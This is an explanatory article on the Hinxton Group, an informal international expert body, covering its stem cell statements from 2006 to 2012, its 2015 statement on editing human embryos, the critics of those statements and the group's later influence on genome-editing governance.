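# The Hinxton Group: informal international expert guidance on stem cells and genome editing, and its use as a precedent for AI

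## The group's origins and its stem cell statements, 2004 to 2012

The Hinxton Group is an international group of scientists, bioethicists, lawyers, journal editors and funders who meet by invitation and publish advice on the ethics and regulation of research on human cells and embryos. Staff at the Johns Hopkins Berman Institute of Bioethics in Baltimore coordinate it, and it is named after the village near Cambridge, England, where its members first met. The group has no legal power, and it publishes its advice in non-binding consensus statements, which list points that all endorsing members accept. It issued four of these on stem cells between 2006 and 2012, and a fifth, on editing the genes of human embryos, in 2015.

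A pluripotent stem cell can develop into any cell type of the body. Scientists first took such cells from human embryos a few days old, which destroys the embryo; since 2007 they have also made them by reprogramming adult human cells. In the early 2000s many laboratories hoped to use nuclear transfer to obtain stem cells matched to a patient. As the PHG Foundation's *Ethical legal and social issues in stem cell research and therapy* (2023) explains, a scientist removes the nucleus from an egg and replaces it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, and the egg then divides like an embryo. The same procedure produced Dolly the sheep, but scientists who use it to obtain stem cells do not intend a pregnancy.

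The germline consists of eggs, sperm, the cells that give rise to them, and early embryos. Genome editing means changing DNA at a chosen place in a cell, and since 2012 scientists have mostly done it with CRISPR-Cas9. It causes most concern when applied to the germline, because descendants can inherit the changes.

The Hinxton statements are soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and codes that set expectations but that governments do not directly enforce. The group is an example of informal expert governance, in which self-selected experts without legal authority try to set norms for scientists, journals, funders and lawmakers to adopt.

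### Conflicting laws and the founding of the group

In 2004, stem cell scientists worked under rules that differed between countries. Debra Mathews of the Berman Institute described the American rules in a talk for the Policy Studies Organization, *Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal money to cell lines that already existed, and laboratories had to keep federally and privately funded work separate. Some states then made the research a crime, while California's voters committed $3 billion to it. Britain permitted nuclear transfer to create embryos for research, but Australia banned it. Israel banned egg donation, so Israeli scientists looked for donors abroad, as the Washington Post reporter Rick Weiss noted in *Rules Would Guide Research Efforts*.

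A scientist who joined a foreign project could therefore wonder whether the work was a crime at home. Sources disagree about how real that danger was. Nelson, in *New stem cell recommendations*, reported that Germany applied its strict law to its citizens even outside the country, and Weiss attributed this to the German constitution. The Australian law professor Loane Skene (2007), in *Undertaking Research in Other Countries*, wrote that no country had tried to extend its stem cell legislation directly beyond its borders, and that states reserve laws that reach abroad for acts like making chemical weapons or sexually abusing children. Both accounts can be true if the German risk came from general provisions and not from a stem cell statute. Ruth Faden, the Berman Institute's director, told VOA for *Expert Panel Devises Global Stem Cell Research Guidelines* that unclear laws deter scientists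 more than clear ones do.

The Hinxton Group formed at its first meeting, on 22 to 24 February 2006. According to Nelson, scientists and bioethicists at Johns Hopkins had begun the project about two years earlier to write voluntary guidelines for international work. Accounts that date the group to 2004 confuse it with that project. London's Science Media Centre called the group "new" in its notice of a briefing on *stem cell policy and practice*, and a Johns Hopkins press release, *Recommendations issued to counter patent, proprietary barriers to sharing stem cell data* (2011), also gives 2006 as the year members first met.

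Sixty people from 14 countries attended, and the Wellcome Trust sponsored the meeting. The group's 2008 statement lists six steering committee members: Faden and Mathews from Johns Hopkins, the biologists Peter Donovan and Robin Lovell-Badge, and the philosophers John Harris and Julian Savulescu. Other invitees varied with the subject. Reproductive biologists came in 2008, and patent scholars in 2010, along with observers from the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Intellectual Property Office. *Stem Cell Research Funding Policies and Dynamic Innovation* (Lévesque, Kim and colleagues, 2014) records that the Greenwall Foundation and the UK Foreign Office also provided money. The 2008 statement lists Greenwall's president as a member. Journal editors took part from the start, and Nelson, in a second report, counted the editor-in-chief of Nature among the members.

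Skene reports that participants endorsed the first statement unanimously, although their countries' laws often differed. Critics questioned the value of a unanimous vote among invited guests. Christianity Today denied that the result was a consensus, and BioEdge, in *Stem Cell Scientists and the Law*, pointed to the presence of Harris and Savulescu, who it said were widely seen as radical utilitarians. The Indian bioethicist Jayapaul Azariah, a member, answered in Nelson's report that the group had worked democratically and had considered diverse moral positions. His answer did not address the complaint about who had been invited.

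### The 2006 statement

The first statement, dated 24 February 2006, has 19 points: seven principles, eight practical strategies and four tasks for the future. Bioethics Today's *The Hinxton Group* reproduces the full text. The steering committee made the case for the statement in *Science*. Its paper, *Integrity in international stem cell research collaborations* (Mathews, Donovan and colleagues, 2006), argued that countries might never agree on standards, but that shared principles could still clarify the terms of collaboration.

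Members accepted that societies may regulate science and that scientists must obey the law. In return, they wanted laws flexible enough for a fast-moving field and clear enough for a scientist to know what is forbidden, where the ban applies and what the penalty is. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, cited Australia, which had reviewed its law after only three years, as a reason for flexibility.

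The group's boldest request was that countries not prosecute or penalise scientists for joining research abroad that is scientifically and ethically defensible and lawful where it takes place. It also asked universities in restrictive countries to let their staff travel for such work unless the law expressly forbids the collaboration. Skene defended this position, arguing that a country that has not extended its ban abroad does not condemn the practice deeply, and that ethical review in the host country should then reassure most objectors. She acknowledged that Australian inspectors can demand a project's records and consent forms at home but have no such power in another country, so objectors have to take foreign oversight on trust.

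For enforcement the group looked mainly to journals, which can refuse a paper. Editors were to ask authors for:

- a description of what each author did, above all when the collaborators' countries have different laws;
- data proving that new embryonic stem cell lines are authentic, and the source of the cells;
- a declaration that the work followed local law and had the approval of the relevant oversight committees;
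- all conflicts of interest and, on request, the research protocols and consent forms.

The group set out these duties just after Hwang Woo-suk's stem cell claims were exposed as fraud. His team in South Korea had reported stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2004 and 11 lines matched to patients in 2005. Weiss reports that planning for the meeting began long before the scandal and that members spent little time on it, but the statement's points on journals reflect it. Lovell-Badge told Nelson that the journal Science could have avoided publishing Hwang's work by applying the stricter rules of clinical journals.

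Outsiders were less sure that editors would cooperate. The lawyer Alta Charo, who had joined the group by 2008, called the demand for authentication a new step but expected some journals to resist acting as investigators. Stephen Minger, a stem cell scientist at King's College London, predicted that not all journals would take part. Shahin Rafii of Cornell University complained that the group should have gone further by challenging restrictive governments and calling for public money. Lovell-Badge replied that the aim was to help scientists from different countries work together, and that it was easier to help countries with no rules.

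In its remaining strategies, the group recommended that scientists deposit new cell lines in national or international banks and that funders check that the people they pay work ethically. It also called for a public database of protocols, consent forms and information sheets for donors, so that each ethics committee would not have to start from scratch. The group planned a website on stem cell policy around the world. At least part of the policy material existed, since Lévesque and colleagues used the group's excerpts of UK policy in their survey. It is unclear whether anyone built the database of protocols.

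Sixty people could agree on all 19 points because they left out the question that divided them most, the moral status of the embryo. The closest they came was a line that any risk of harm should be in proportion to the expected benefit, which Faden told Weiss protects only people already born, such as egg donors and patients. Skene noted that the group did not even require scientists to justify the number of embryos they use. The omission was not unusual, since international medical guidelines had also avoided the subject. But it means the agreement shows only that people who accept embryo research under oversight can agree on how to oversee it. Skene could not imagine a similar consensus on research that provokes still deeper objections.

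### Eggs and sperm from stem cells, 2008

Two of the four future tasks in 2006 concerned subjects for which members thought existing ethical codes inadequate: mixtures of human and animal cells, and eggs and sperm made from stem cells. More than 40 people met to discuss the second subject. The meeting resulted in the Hinxton Group's *Consensus Statement* (2008), dated 11 April.

Laboratory-made eggs and sperm could help people left infertile by cancer treatment and give scientists a plentiful supply for studying how chromosomes go wrong. But the only way to prove that such an egg or sperm works is through fertilisation, and the resulting embryo must grow to about 100 cells before anyone can judge it. The research therefore means creating embryos in order to test and destroy them, however good the technique becomes. Mathews, Donovan and colleagues (2009) acknowledged in *Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived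 Gametes*, the steering committee's account of the meeting, that this would be unacceptable to people who give embryos full moral status, and unlawful in several countries with otherwise permissive rules.

The group proposed two rules for policymakers. The first is to separate objections about safety and technique from other moral objections, because more research may settle the former while the latter may stay in dispute indefinitely. The second is that governments should not restrict research because of "divergent moral convictions" alone, but only when there is reasonable concern about a demonstrable risk of harm to persons, institutions or society. Any restriction should cover only the part of the research that has proved unacceptable and should be in proportion to what is at stake. The group later repeated both rules almost unchanged in its *Statement on Genome Editing Technologies and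 Human Germline Genetic Modification* (2015).

The first rule helps to sort the objections in a debate. In Progress Educational Trust's report on the statement, Josephine Quintavalle of the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics objected that the technique goes against natural reproduction and that it could pass infertility on to the children. Experiments can test the second objection but not the first. The second rule is much more contestable. Somebody who believes that an embryo is a person sees demonstrable harm to a person whenever a laboratory destroys one, and the rule counts against this objection only if "persons" excludes embryos. The group therefore took a side on the question it had avoided in 2006, and gave no argument for its position. In the same report, Harris said that for now "the main ethical issue is to ensure that the science can continue". The 2009 paper was more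 guarded, and left societies to decide which means and ends they accept.

The group set strict conditions for using these cells in reproduction. Oversight had to exist before anyone tried to start a pregnancy with them, and first attempts should take place only as research, with long-term monitoring of the children. Cell donors would have to consent specifically to reproductive use. The 2009 paper concluded that this ruled out using tissue from fetuses or minors, or from the dead unless they had agreed in writing. The paper cited the precedent of in vitro fertilisation, which doctors had introduced with very little oversight, and data on its effects were still scant.

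The group also forecast that scientists would derive human eggs and sperm from stem cells, "in whole or at least in part", within 5 to 15 years (between 2013 and 2023), but warned that the pace of science is hard to predict. Progress Educational Trust misreported this as a forecast of clinical use.

The forecast failed. In January 2023, less than three months before the period ended, Chapman's *Do Pluripotent Stem Cells Offer a New Path to Reproduction?* reported that nobody had yet turned human stem cells into eggs or sperm. The Gurdon Institute's *Reporter cell lines for epigenetic pathways* lists what scientists had achieved: cells resembling the precursors of eggs and sperm, cells resembling an early stage of egg development, and part of the path to sperm. The first was not new, since the 2008 statement already describes human cells with features of the earliest germ cells. Research in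 mice has gone much further. In 2009 the best result was a litter that died soon after birth, but the Center for Genetics and Society's *Lab-Made Gametes Take Center Stage* reports live births from laboratory-made mouse eggs and sperm. It identifies maturing human precursor cells as a main obstacle. Lancaster University's *In vitro gametogenesis* also reports that the notable progress has been in animals. By 2026 the forecast's outer limit was three years past, and the most advanced human results in these accounts are still immature cells.

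The steering committee had corrected itself early. In its 2009 paper, it expected human eggs and sperm "probably not for at least a decade", with clinical use several years after that, and this more cautious forecast has proved correct. The subject also moved to a larger body, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which is the field's professional association. When the society revised its guidelines, its working group published a report, Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021), *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*. Three of the report's 11 authors, Amander Clark, Azim Surani and Mathews, had been members of the Hinxton Group in 2008.

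### Data, materials and patents, 2011

The third statement left embryos aside and dealt with ownership. Members met in Manchester in November 2010 and published on 24 January 2011, at an event in Washington with the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Their argument was that patents do unusual damage in this field because of how cells develop. One early cell type gives rise to many later ones, as a trunk gives rise to branches, so a patent near the trunk works like a tollbooth on everything above it. The group made five recommendations:

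1. Set up two public databases, one of all stem cell lines in research use worldwide and one of stem cell patents, both linked to existing registries.
2. Support an international network of stem cell banks and tissue repositories with common standards.
3. Reward the sharing of data and materials, and have funders, institutions and journals insist on it, including useful negative results.
4. Explore collective management of patents, for example through patent pools, in which owners agree not to enforce their patents against one another or against the pool's licensees.
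5. License on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and reserve research rights for non-profit institutions.

The following month, *Access to Stem Cells and Data* (Mathews, Graff and colleagues, 2011), a companion article in Science, addressed the same problem. It proposed a central portal to existing resources such as the UK Stem Cell Bank, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Scientists highlight patenting problem in stem cell research*.

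The patent lawyer Kevin Noonan criticized the statement on the blog Patent Docs. He found several of the recommendations sensible, but objected that the preamble asserted without evidence that patents slow stem cell research and deter investors. He argued that the basic patents would expire within 7 to 10 years, probably before most therapies reached the market. He also argued that patents attract investment early, when a field most needs it, and require inventors to disclose how their inventions work. He opposed having funders and journals make sharing a condition of grants and publication, because scientists might turn to private money and disclose less. The computer industry, he said, had developed common standards and shared licences without outside pressure.

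Noonan's criticism of the evidence was strong. A group that asks an entire field to change how it handles property should show how often patents have blocked projects, and the passages he quotes offer only an impression that delays may be frequent enough to justify action. Gregory Graff, an economist on the group's executive committee, replied below the article, but only to say that the conveners bore the main responsibility for the text. But Noonan's own predictions about investment and disclosure were no better supported. The charge of compulsion is also weaker than it sounds, because the group could compel nobody and soft law usually takes effect through conditions on grants and publication. The statement cited a reporting standard for gene-activity data that about 50 journals had adopted.

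These recommendations are not known to have led to a global registry, a patent database or a patent pool. In April 2011 the planners of a data-sharing project, the Stem Cell Commons (2011), put the Science article on their reading list. In a 2014 survey, Lévesque and colleagues found that several funders, including Canada's Stem Cell Network and Britain's Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, had policies matching parts of the group's advice, though a match does not show that the group caused the policy. Funders were also moving towards limited sharing, open only to researchers in the same region or with the same funding source. Lévesque and colleagues credited the international bodies, including the Hinxton Group, with a "moderate impact" on national strategies. They also found that the group's fifth recommendation did not make clear whether universities still count as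 non-profit when they work with companies, as they often do.

In 2012 the group issued a fourth statement, which applied the recommendations on sharing to Japan and China. Lévesque and colleagues thought it might have overemphasized cultural differences, and that it gave no concrete guidance on how to secure open access.

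## The 2015 statement on editing human embryos

Three years after its fourth stem cell statement, the Hinxton Group turned to genome editing. By then, a laboratory in China had become the first to edit the genes of human embryos, and scientists disagreed about whether anyone should do it again.

### The Guangzhou experiment and the calls for a moratorium

CRISPR-Cas9 combines Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, with a short RNA molecule that guides it to a matching sequence. The cell usually repairs the cut by rejoining the ends, which introduces small errors, but sometimes it copies a template instead. Scientists can supply a template that contains the change they want.

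In April 2015, Liang, Xu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported that they had tried to edit genes in human embryos. Their paper was *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes*. They targeted the gene for beta-globin, part of the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Faults in this gene cause the disease beta-thalassaemia. The team avoided normal embryos for ethical reasons and used fertilised eggs that two sperm had entered. Between 2 and 5 per cent of eggs fertilised in the laboratory are like this, and clinics discard them because they never develop normally.

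Cas9 had cut the target gene in 28 of the 54 embryos that the team analysed. Only four of these had copied the supplied template, while seven had copied a similar neighbouring gene, which creates unwanted mutations. The enzyme also cut DNA in other places, including two where the same guide had caused no detectable cuts in cultured human cells. Liang and colleagues concluded that clinical use might be premature. Their template contained only marker changes that do not alter the protein, so BBC News' *GM embryos 'essential', says report* overstated the result by describing it as the correction of errors that cause a blood disorder.

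Rumours of such an experiment had reached other scientists weeks earlier. Several called for a moratorium, or temporary halt, but they differed over what it should cover. On 12 March Edward Lanphier, chairman of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and four co-authors asked scientists not to modify human embryos even for research, according to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*. They feared that a public outcry would hold back promising therapies, above all somatic editing, which changes a patient's body cells without affecting descendants. Cussins (2015) noted in *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?* that some of the five worked with a gene-editing company. A week later, prominent scientists and bioethicists writing in Science strongly discouraged clinical attempts but encouraged research, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research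 called for a moratorium on clinical use alone. The US National Institutes of Health refused to fund any gene editing of embryos.

Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu rejected the case for a halt. Their letter answering Lanphier, *Germ-line editing*, called his reasoning "seriously flawed". They argued that the effects of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) on later generations were also unpredictable when doctors introduced it, and that smoking and late fatherhood alter the germline, yet nobody proposes restricting them. They added that research ethics rules already prevent unsafe work. By September, Gyngell and Douglas were on the Hinxton Group's steering committee, where Savulescu had served in 2008.

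### The Manchester meeting and its members

The group met in Manchester on 3 and 4 September 2015, according to its press release, which RegMedNet published as *Human genome editing research is essential, says Hinxton Group*. The group released its statement on 9 September, as Grant reported the next day in *Tide Shifting on Embryo Gene Editing?*.

Twenty-two people endorsed the text, including the eight members of the steering committee and editors from Nature, Nature Methods and Science. Another eight people attended as observers, and their jobs prevented them from formally endorsing it. Three came from the Wellcome Trust, three from the Medical Research Council, one from the Royal Society and one from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), Britain's embryo regulator. The Wellcome Trust and the Medical Research Council also helped pay for the work. The group therefore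 had direct access to the British bodies most likely to use its advice, though it could not claim their endorsement.

It had much less reach elsewhere. Only seven of the 22 endorsers listed an employer outside Britain and the United States, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, described the group on its blog as mostly anglophone and mostly academic. No endorser gave an address in China, where the experiment had taken place. Haoyi Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to the meeting but could not attend in person because of travel difficulties. In 2008 the Hinxton Group had listed four members with addresses in China. One of them, Liuhong Cai, worked at a hospital of Sun Yat-sen University, listed under its Chinese name, Zhongshan University.

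The range of opinion was narrow too. According to the Hinxton Group, every participant was willing to consider clinical reproductive use. Many outsiders were unwilling to do so. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, said that people had almost universally viewed altering the germline for clinical purposes as "a line that should not be crossed". Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the main figures behind CRISPR, told BBC News that she did not find it acceptable to change traits that pass down the generations. The group's agreement that some uses might one day be acceptable would have been more informative if people with such views had taken part.

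Some members also advised other bodies. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a critic found the same few experts on several advisory projects and Robin Lovell-Badge on every project compared. Lovell-Badge had disclosed in 2015 that he was working on the joint initiative of the American, Chinese and British academies and sat on an HFEA advisory committee. Such overlap helps ideas spread between these bodies, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between bodies with no members in common.

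### Research on embryos

The statement has 14 points. Members agreed that genome editing has "tremendous value to basic research" and great potential for somatic use, but was "not sufficiently developed" for "clinical reproductive purposes at this time". "Clinical reproductive purposes" refers to heritable genome editing, meaning editing the germline in order to start a pregnancy.

In the first point, the group divided basic research into four kinds:

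1. work to understand and improve the editing technique itself;
2. work that uses editing to answer questions about human and animal biology;
3. work that provides early data for somatic treatments;
4. work to find out whether safe reproductive use is plausible.

The division matters because someone who opposes heritable editing can still support the first three. The group concluded that worries about reproductive use should not hold up scientifically defensible research. As an example, Lovell-Badge said in the press release that most knowledge of early development comes from mice, but gene activity and even some cell types are very different in human embryos. Disabling a gene in a human embryo can show what it does there, and the results might improve IVF or help to prevent miscarriages without anyone editing a future child.

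The second point is a proposal for a "detailed but flexible roadmap" towards standards of safety and efficacy. It deals mainly with two technical problems, which the steering committee explained more fully two months later in a *Nature* comment, *A path through the thicket* (Mathews and Lovell-Badge, 2015).

Off-target changes are unintended changes to DNA away from the chosen site. Experiments in mice and human cell lines suggested that they are few compared with the mutations that arise naturally in each generation. But natural mutations fall more or less at random, while the guide RNA influences where off-target cuts occur, so the location of off-target changes may matter more than their number. They are also hard to find in an embryo. A scientist can grow millions of copies of an edited sperm-producing stem cell and sequence a sample, but an early embryo yields only one or a few cells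 for testing. Under the roadmap, scientists would therefore compare edited genomes with those of the parents or of unedited sibling embryos.

Mosaicism means that an embryo's cells differ genetically, for instance because only some contain the edit. It arises when a scientist edits an embryo that already has several cells, but it can also follow editing at the one-cell stage if the enzyme misses one copy of the gene or the cell divides before editing is complete. Testing a few cells of a mosaic embryo reveals little about the rest. Mathews and Lovell-Badge warned that even if 80 per cent of an embryo's cells were edited, the fetus might have a much smaller share of edited cells, because most of it can descend from one or a few early cells and edited cells may survive or divide slightly less well.

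Mosaicism also explains the statement's third and most contentious point. The group distinguished non-viable embryos left over from IVF, viable leftover embryos, and embryos created for research. Non-viable embryos raise the least moral concern, but their DNA repair may be faulty, and editing depends on repair. Most leftover embryos are past the one-cell stage, and clinics usually release them for research only when they have eight cells or more. Experiments in which every cell must contain the edit will therefore "probably require the creation of embryos specifically for research".

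The Guangzhou results suggest that editing one-cell embryos may not be enough to prevent mosaics, because Liang's team used fertilised eggs and still obtained them. But clinic staff had identified those eggs 16 to 19 hours after adding sperm and then frozen them, and the steering committee thought that scientists might have to inject the editing components just after fertilisation or even during it. Only eight countries then allowed scientists to create embryos for such work: Belgium, China, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which allowed it only without federal money.

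BioEdge's *Stem cell researchers reopen embryo experimentation debate* drew attention to this passage and predicted a storm of protest. The group gave good scientific reasons for creating embryos but did not address the moral objection to making them in order to destroy them. It asked scientists to think carefully about which category of embryo they use and to share methods and data openly, because embryos are scarce. It also suggested that countries permitting embryo research review whether their policies fit genome editing.

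### Conditions for clinical use

Points 4 to 9 concern treatment. The group held that any clinical use, somatic or reproductive, falls under medical licensing authorities and is premature until research has shown it to be safe and effective. It added that there "may be morally acceptable uses of this technology in human reproduction" once safety and efficacy are established, governance is in place, and there has been further debate.

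The group described possible changes ranging from correcting mutations that cause serious disease, to adding protection against disease, to enhancement. It said that before moving forward, decision-makers should consider who would get access, how great the need is and whether an accepted alternative exists. It also called for work on how the issues differ between editing eggs and sperm, editing embryos and editing a fetus.

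The statement was less clear about who should decide. Point 5 called for international and regional debate about which uses are permissible, but point 7 left the choice to individual societies. The statement did not explain what should happen if one society approves a use that most others reject, although people can travel for treatment and their children will inherit the changes wherever they live. The group had faced a similar difficulty in 2006 over research abroad, when it asked restrictive countries to tolerate the laws of permissive ones.

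Point 9, the strictest, extends the group's 2008 conditions for laboratory-made eggs and sperm to genome editing. Oversight must be in place first, early attempts must be done only as research, and the children must be monitored long term. The group added that regulators would need to decide what levels of off-target changes and mosaicism are acceptable, and that long-term monitoring is itself a burden.

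### Governance and the reuse of earlier statements

Much of the remaining text came from the group's earlier statements. The authors marked five points as wholly or partly based on them, and a comparison with the text in Bioethics Today shows that a sixth contains an unmarked phrase from the 2006 statement.

| 2015 point | Subject | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Oversight before reproductive use | 2008, recommendation 3 |
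| 10 | Balance between free inquiry and social values | 2006, point 6 (one phrase, unmarked) |
| 11 | Separating safety objections from other moral objections | 2008, recommendation 4 |
| 12 | Duties of journal editors | 2006, point 10 |
| 13 | Cautious and flexible regulation | 2008, recommendation 5 |
| 14 | Limits on restricting research | 2008, recommendation 6 |

Every governance point has some precedent, and most of the new thinking is in the first eight points. Reusing old rules made it easier for the group to agree in two days, and it shows that the group applied the same principles to different techniques. But some of those rules suited the new problem better than others.

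Point 12, on the duties of editors, repeats the declarations that the group had wanted from authors in 2006. These declarations do little where local rules are weak, because a clinic that does not intend to publish has no reason to follow editors' requirements. Weak local rules were the group's main fear in 2015, since IVF is poorly regulated in some countries and unregulated clinics were already selling supposed stem cell treatments.

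The group also repeated its claim that further research could settle technical and safety objections. Other scientists doubted this for heritable editing. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, quotes a joint statement by the American and Japanese gene therapy societies, which argued that nobody could analyse the results of human germline modification "for decades or generations". The Hinxton roadmap includes studies of animals over several generations, which reduce the uncertainty, but researchers would still have to wait for human evidence.

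Point 14 repeats the rule that "divergent moral convictions" alone do not justify restricting research. BioEdge read it as a demand that governments put scientific progress ahead of ethical concerns. That reading is too broad, because the group accepted restrictions based on risks of harm to people or society, which are ethical concerns. But it does fit how the group treated objections based on the embryo's moral status, for the same reason as in 2008.

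The group said it had discussed the moral status of embryos but had not sought consensus on it, because it considered the question unresolvable outside particular cultural contexts. It said it had tried and failed to agree on a few uses of embryos in research, which it did not name. Nor could it agree on which clinical uses might be acceptable, because members could not judge whether a case was compelling without its details.

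### The steering committee's comment in Nature

The Nature comment of 12 November gave a fuller account of that disagreement. Its authors stated that they were presenting the steering committee's views, which were not necessarily those of the whole group. (The committee also published the statement itself in the American Journal of Bioethics in December, as Chan, Donovan and colleagues (2015), in *Genome editing technologies and human germline genetic modification*.)

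The members discussed correcting the mutations behind Tay–Sachs disease, cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease, disabling the CCR5 gene to give resistance to HIV, and increasing muscle mass. They could not even agree on whether to list possible uses, because some feared that readers would take a list as tacit approval. All of them valued embryo editing research, so a more varied group would probably have found it even harder to agree.

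The comment's main new proposal was a model regulatory framework, specific enough to be useful but general enough for national regulators to adopt quickly. Mathews and Lovell-Badge cited the influence of the International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines as a precedent, but acknowledged that only local authorities can stop clinics from offering unproven treatments. They wanted clear legal boundaries with penalties, as in Britain, where the HFEA regulates the use of eggs, sperm and embryos. This was a more realistic approach to rogue clinics than the statement's rules for editors. However, the committee did not draft the framework, and the framework depended on governments that had so far regulated fertility clinics loosely.

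The committee acknowledged that little was known about public engagement. In 2009 the National Institutes of Health received nearly 50,000 comments on its draft stem cell guidelines, about 16,000 of them from people who opposed the research on moral grounds. When the final guidelines did not reflect their views, opponents sued, and the litigation lasted four years. The committee preferred the HFEA's consultation on mitochondrial replacement, a technique that replaces faulty DNA outside the cell nucleus, which had used workshops, focus groups and surveys. But it admitted that nobody had defined in advance what would count as success. The statement therefore called for "inclusive, deliberative processes" without offering a tested method.

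### Is the roadmap already a step towards clinical use?

In a blog post in September 2015, a week after the statement, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics challenged the separation of research from clinical use. The Hinxton Group had called for a roadmap "prior to any movement toward human reproductive applications". But the roadmap includes studying the health of edited individuals and their descendants, and the Council argued that planning such work is already part of a movement towards reproductive use. The Council had found in an earlier report that roadmaps help to build and promote a shared vision of where a technology should go.

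Sarah Chan of the steering committee had defended the separation in the press release. She argued that regulators should distinguish research from reproduction by whether anyone will ever implant the embryos. Regulators can enforce that distinction, since a ban on implantation leaves laboratory work untouched. She also argued that restricting research because clinical use is premature would keep clinical use "forever premature and dangerous, for want of better knowledge". But this supports the Nuffield Council's point, because if clinical use will remain premature without research, some of that research is preparation for clinical use.

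The best answer to the objection is the group's own list of four kinds of research. The first three have purposes that do not depend on edited children, so the separation holds for them, but it does not hold for the fourth or for much of the roadmap. This does not make the roadmap wrong, because the studies could also show that heritable editing is too dangerous, and the group required public debate even after a technique proves safe. But it does mean that the public should have a say before scientists draw up the roadmap, which the group did not require.

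### The missing moratorium

The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler published his assessment, *Perspectives on Hinxton Human Germline Modification Statement*, the day after the statement's release. He mostly agreed with the statement and strongly supported continued laboratory research. He criticized the group for neither backing nor rejecting a moratorium on clinical use, and for not weighing specific risks against benefits. The second criticism is only partly fair, because the group did name off-target changes, mosaicism and unequal access as concerns, though it did not estimate how serious they were or compare them with the benefits for any particular disease.

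The Hinxton statement's silence on a moratorium was not unusual, as only nine of the 61 statements from 2015 to 2018 that Brokowski reviewed expressly called for one. She counted it among seven that opposed heritable editing for the present but were expressly open to it under certain conditions. She also found that it encouraged public input without asking for a societal consensus. In December 2015, *On Human Gene Editing*, the Washington summit organisers' statement in *Issues in Science and Technology*, made such a consensus a condition of heritable editing.

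Knoepfler thought a moratorium would discourage rogue attempts and make peers and institutions more likely to punish anyone who went ahead. It might also persuade lawmakers that scientists were acting responsibly, so that they would not ban laboratory research as well. He accepted that a moratorium could delay useful treatments, but expected that continuing research could justify lifting it.

The group's phrase "not sufficiently developed at this time" is a judgement about the technique, so a scientist who believes that he has solved the technical problems can disagree with it and proceed. A moratorium is a request that everyone wait until others have agreed that the problems are solved. The group's requirement of prior oversight came closer to a moratorium, but the group did not specify who would decide that the oversight was adequate. Gyngell and his co-authors had argued that existing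 ethics rules made a special halt unnecessary, which is plausible in a well-regulated hospital but much less so in the loosely regulated clinics that the group feared. Knoepfler thought that a few people would probably try heritable editing even under a moratorium, but that without one there might not be the few years needed for a careful debate.

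## Influence and failure in genome editing, 2015 to 2026

Less than three months after the Hinxton Group published its statement, the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held the first international summit on human gene editing in Washington. The summit's organising committee issued a statement that agreed with the Hinxton text on most points. The two differed mainly on what role society should have in the decision, and this became one of the field's central disputes.

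### The Washington summit's extra condition

David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, chaired the 12-member committee. According to its statement in Issues in Science and Technology, the committee wanted intensive laboratory research to continue, including on embryos, as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The members left somatic editing to existing regulators and listed off-target changes and mosaicism among the risks of germline editing. The Hinxton Group had already taken all these positions.

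The committee went further than the Hinxton Group on heritable editing. The group had called the technique insufficiently developed, but the committee called any clinical use "irresponsible" until scientists had weighed the risks, benefits and alternatives and resolved the safety and efficacy issues, and until there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

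Under the Hinxton terms, a country could debate a use, set up oversight and go ahead once the technique was safe, even if the public remained divided. The Washington terms rule that out. But the committee did not define whose society had to agree, how broadly, or who would announce that agreement had been reached, and it accepted that each nation has authority within its territory. Opponents of a use can therefore easily object that the condition has not been met, but it is hard to check whether they are right. The committee asked the academies to set up a permanent international forum, open to patients, people with disabilities and faith leaders among others, which might have clarified what the condition required.

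### Signs of the Hinxton Group's influence

In July 2024, a subcommittee of China's national science ethics committee issued guidelines on human genome editing, which *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) quotes at length. The guidelines call clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible until the benefits, risks and alternatives are understood and balanced, safety and effectiveness are resolved, and there is "a broad social consensus". They repeat the Washington statement's conditions in nearly the same words nine years later, which is good evidence of its influence. No comparable borrowing from the Hinxton statement is known.

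Reuters reported the statement's main points the day after its release, in *Expert group says embryo genetic modification should be allowed* (2015), but the headline did not make clear that this meant only research. Later writers often left the statement out. In *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021) listed seven especially influential reports, the earliest from September 2016. Zou and colleagues' history of 2015 goes from the Guangzhou experiment to the Washington summit without mentioning the group.

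The Hinxton Group seems most likely to have had influence in Britain, whose main funders and embryo regulator, the HFEA, had observers at its meeting. At most, though, the group made the HFEA's decision to allow embryo editing easier to defend. The Wellcome Trust, the Medical Research Council and three other organisations published a joint statement supporting genome editing research, including on embryos, on 2 September 2015, the day before the meeting opened. Later that month it emerged that Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London had asked the HFEA for permission to edit embryos. The HFEA agreed in February 2016, with a licence that covered embryos donated by IVF patients and did not allow them to be implanted. The Hinxton Group had defended this kind of basic research, but Niakan must have planned her work before the group's statement appeared, and British law had allowed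 such licences since 1990.

The Hinxton Group may also have had influence through the International Society for Stem Cell Research. Zou and colleagues report that the society's 2021 guidelines moved heritable editing from the "prohibited" category to one for research "currently not permitted". This matches the Hinxton position that reproductive use was premature but not wrong in itself, and Debra Mathews of the Hinxton steering committee had served on the society's working group. But the Washington committee had also said the question should be revisited regularly, so the change may have had another source.

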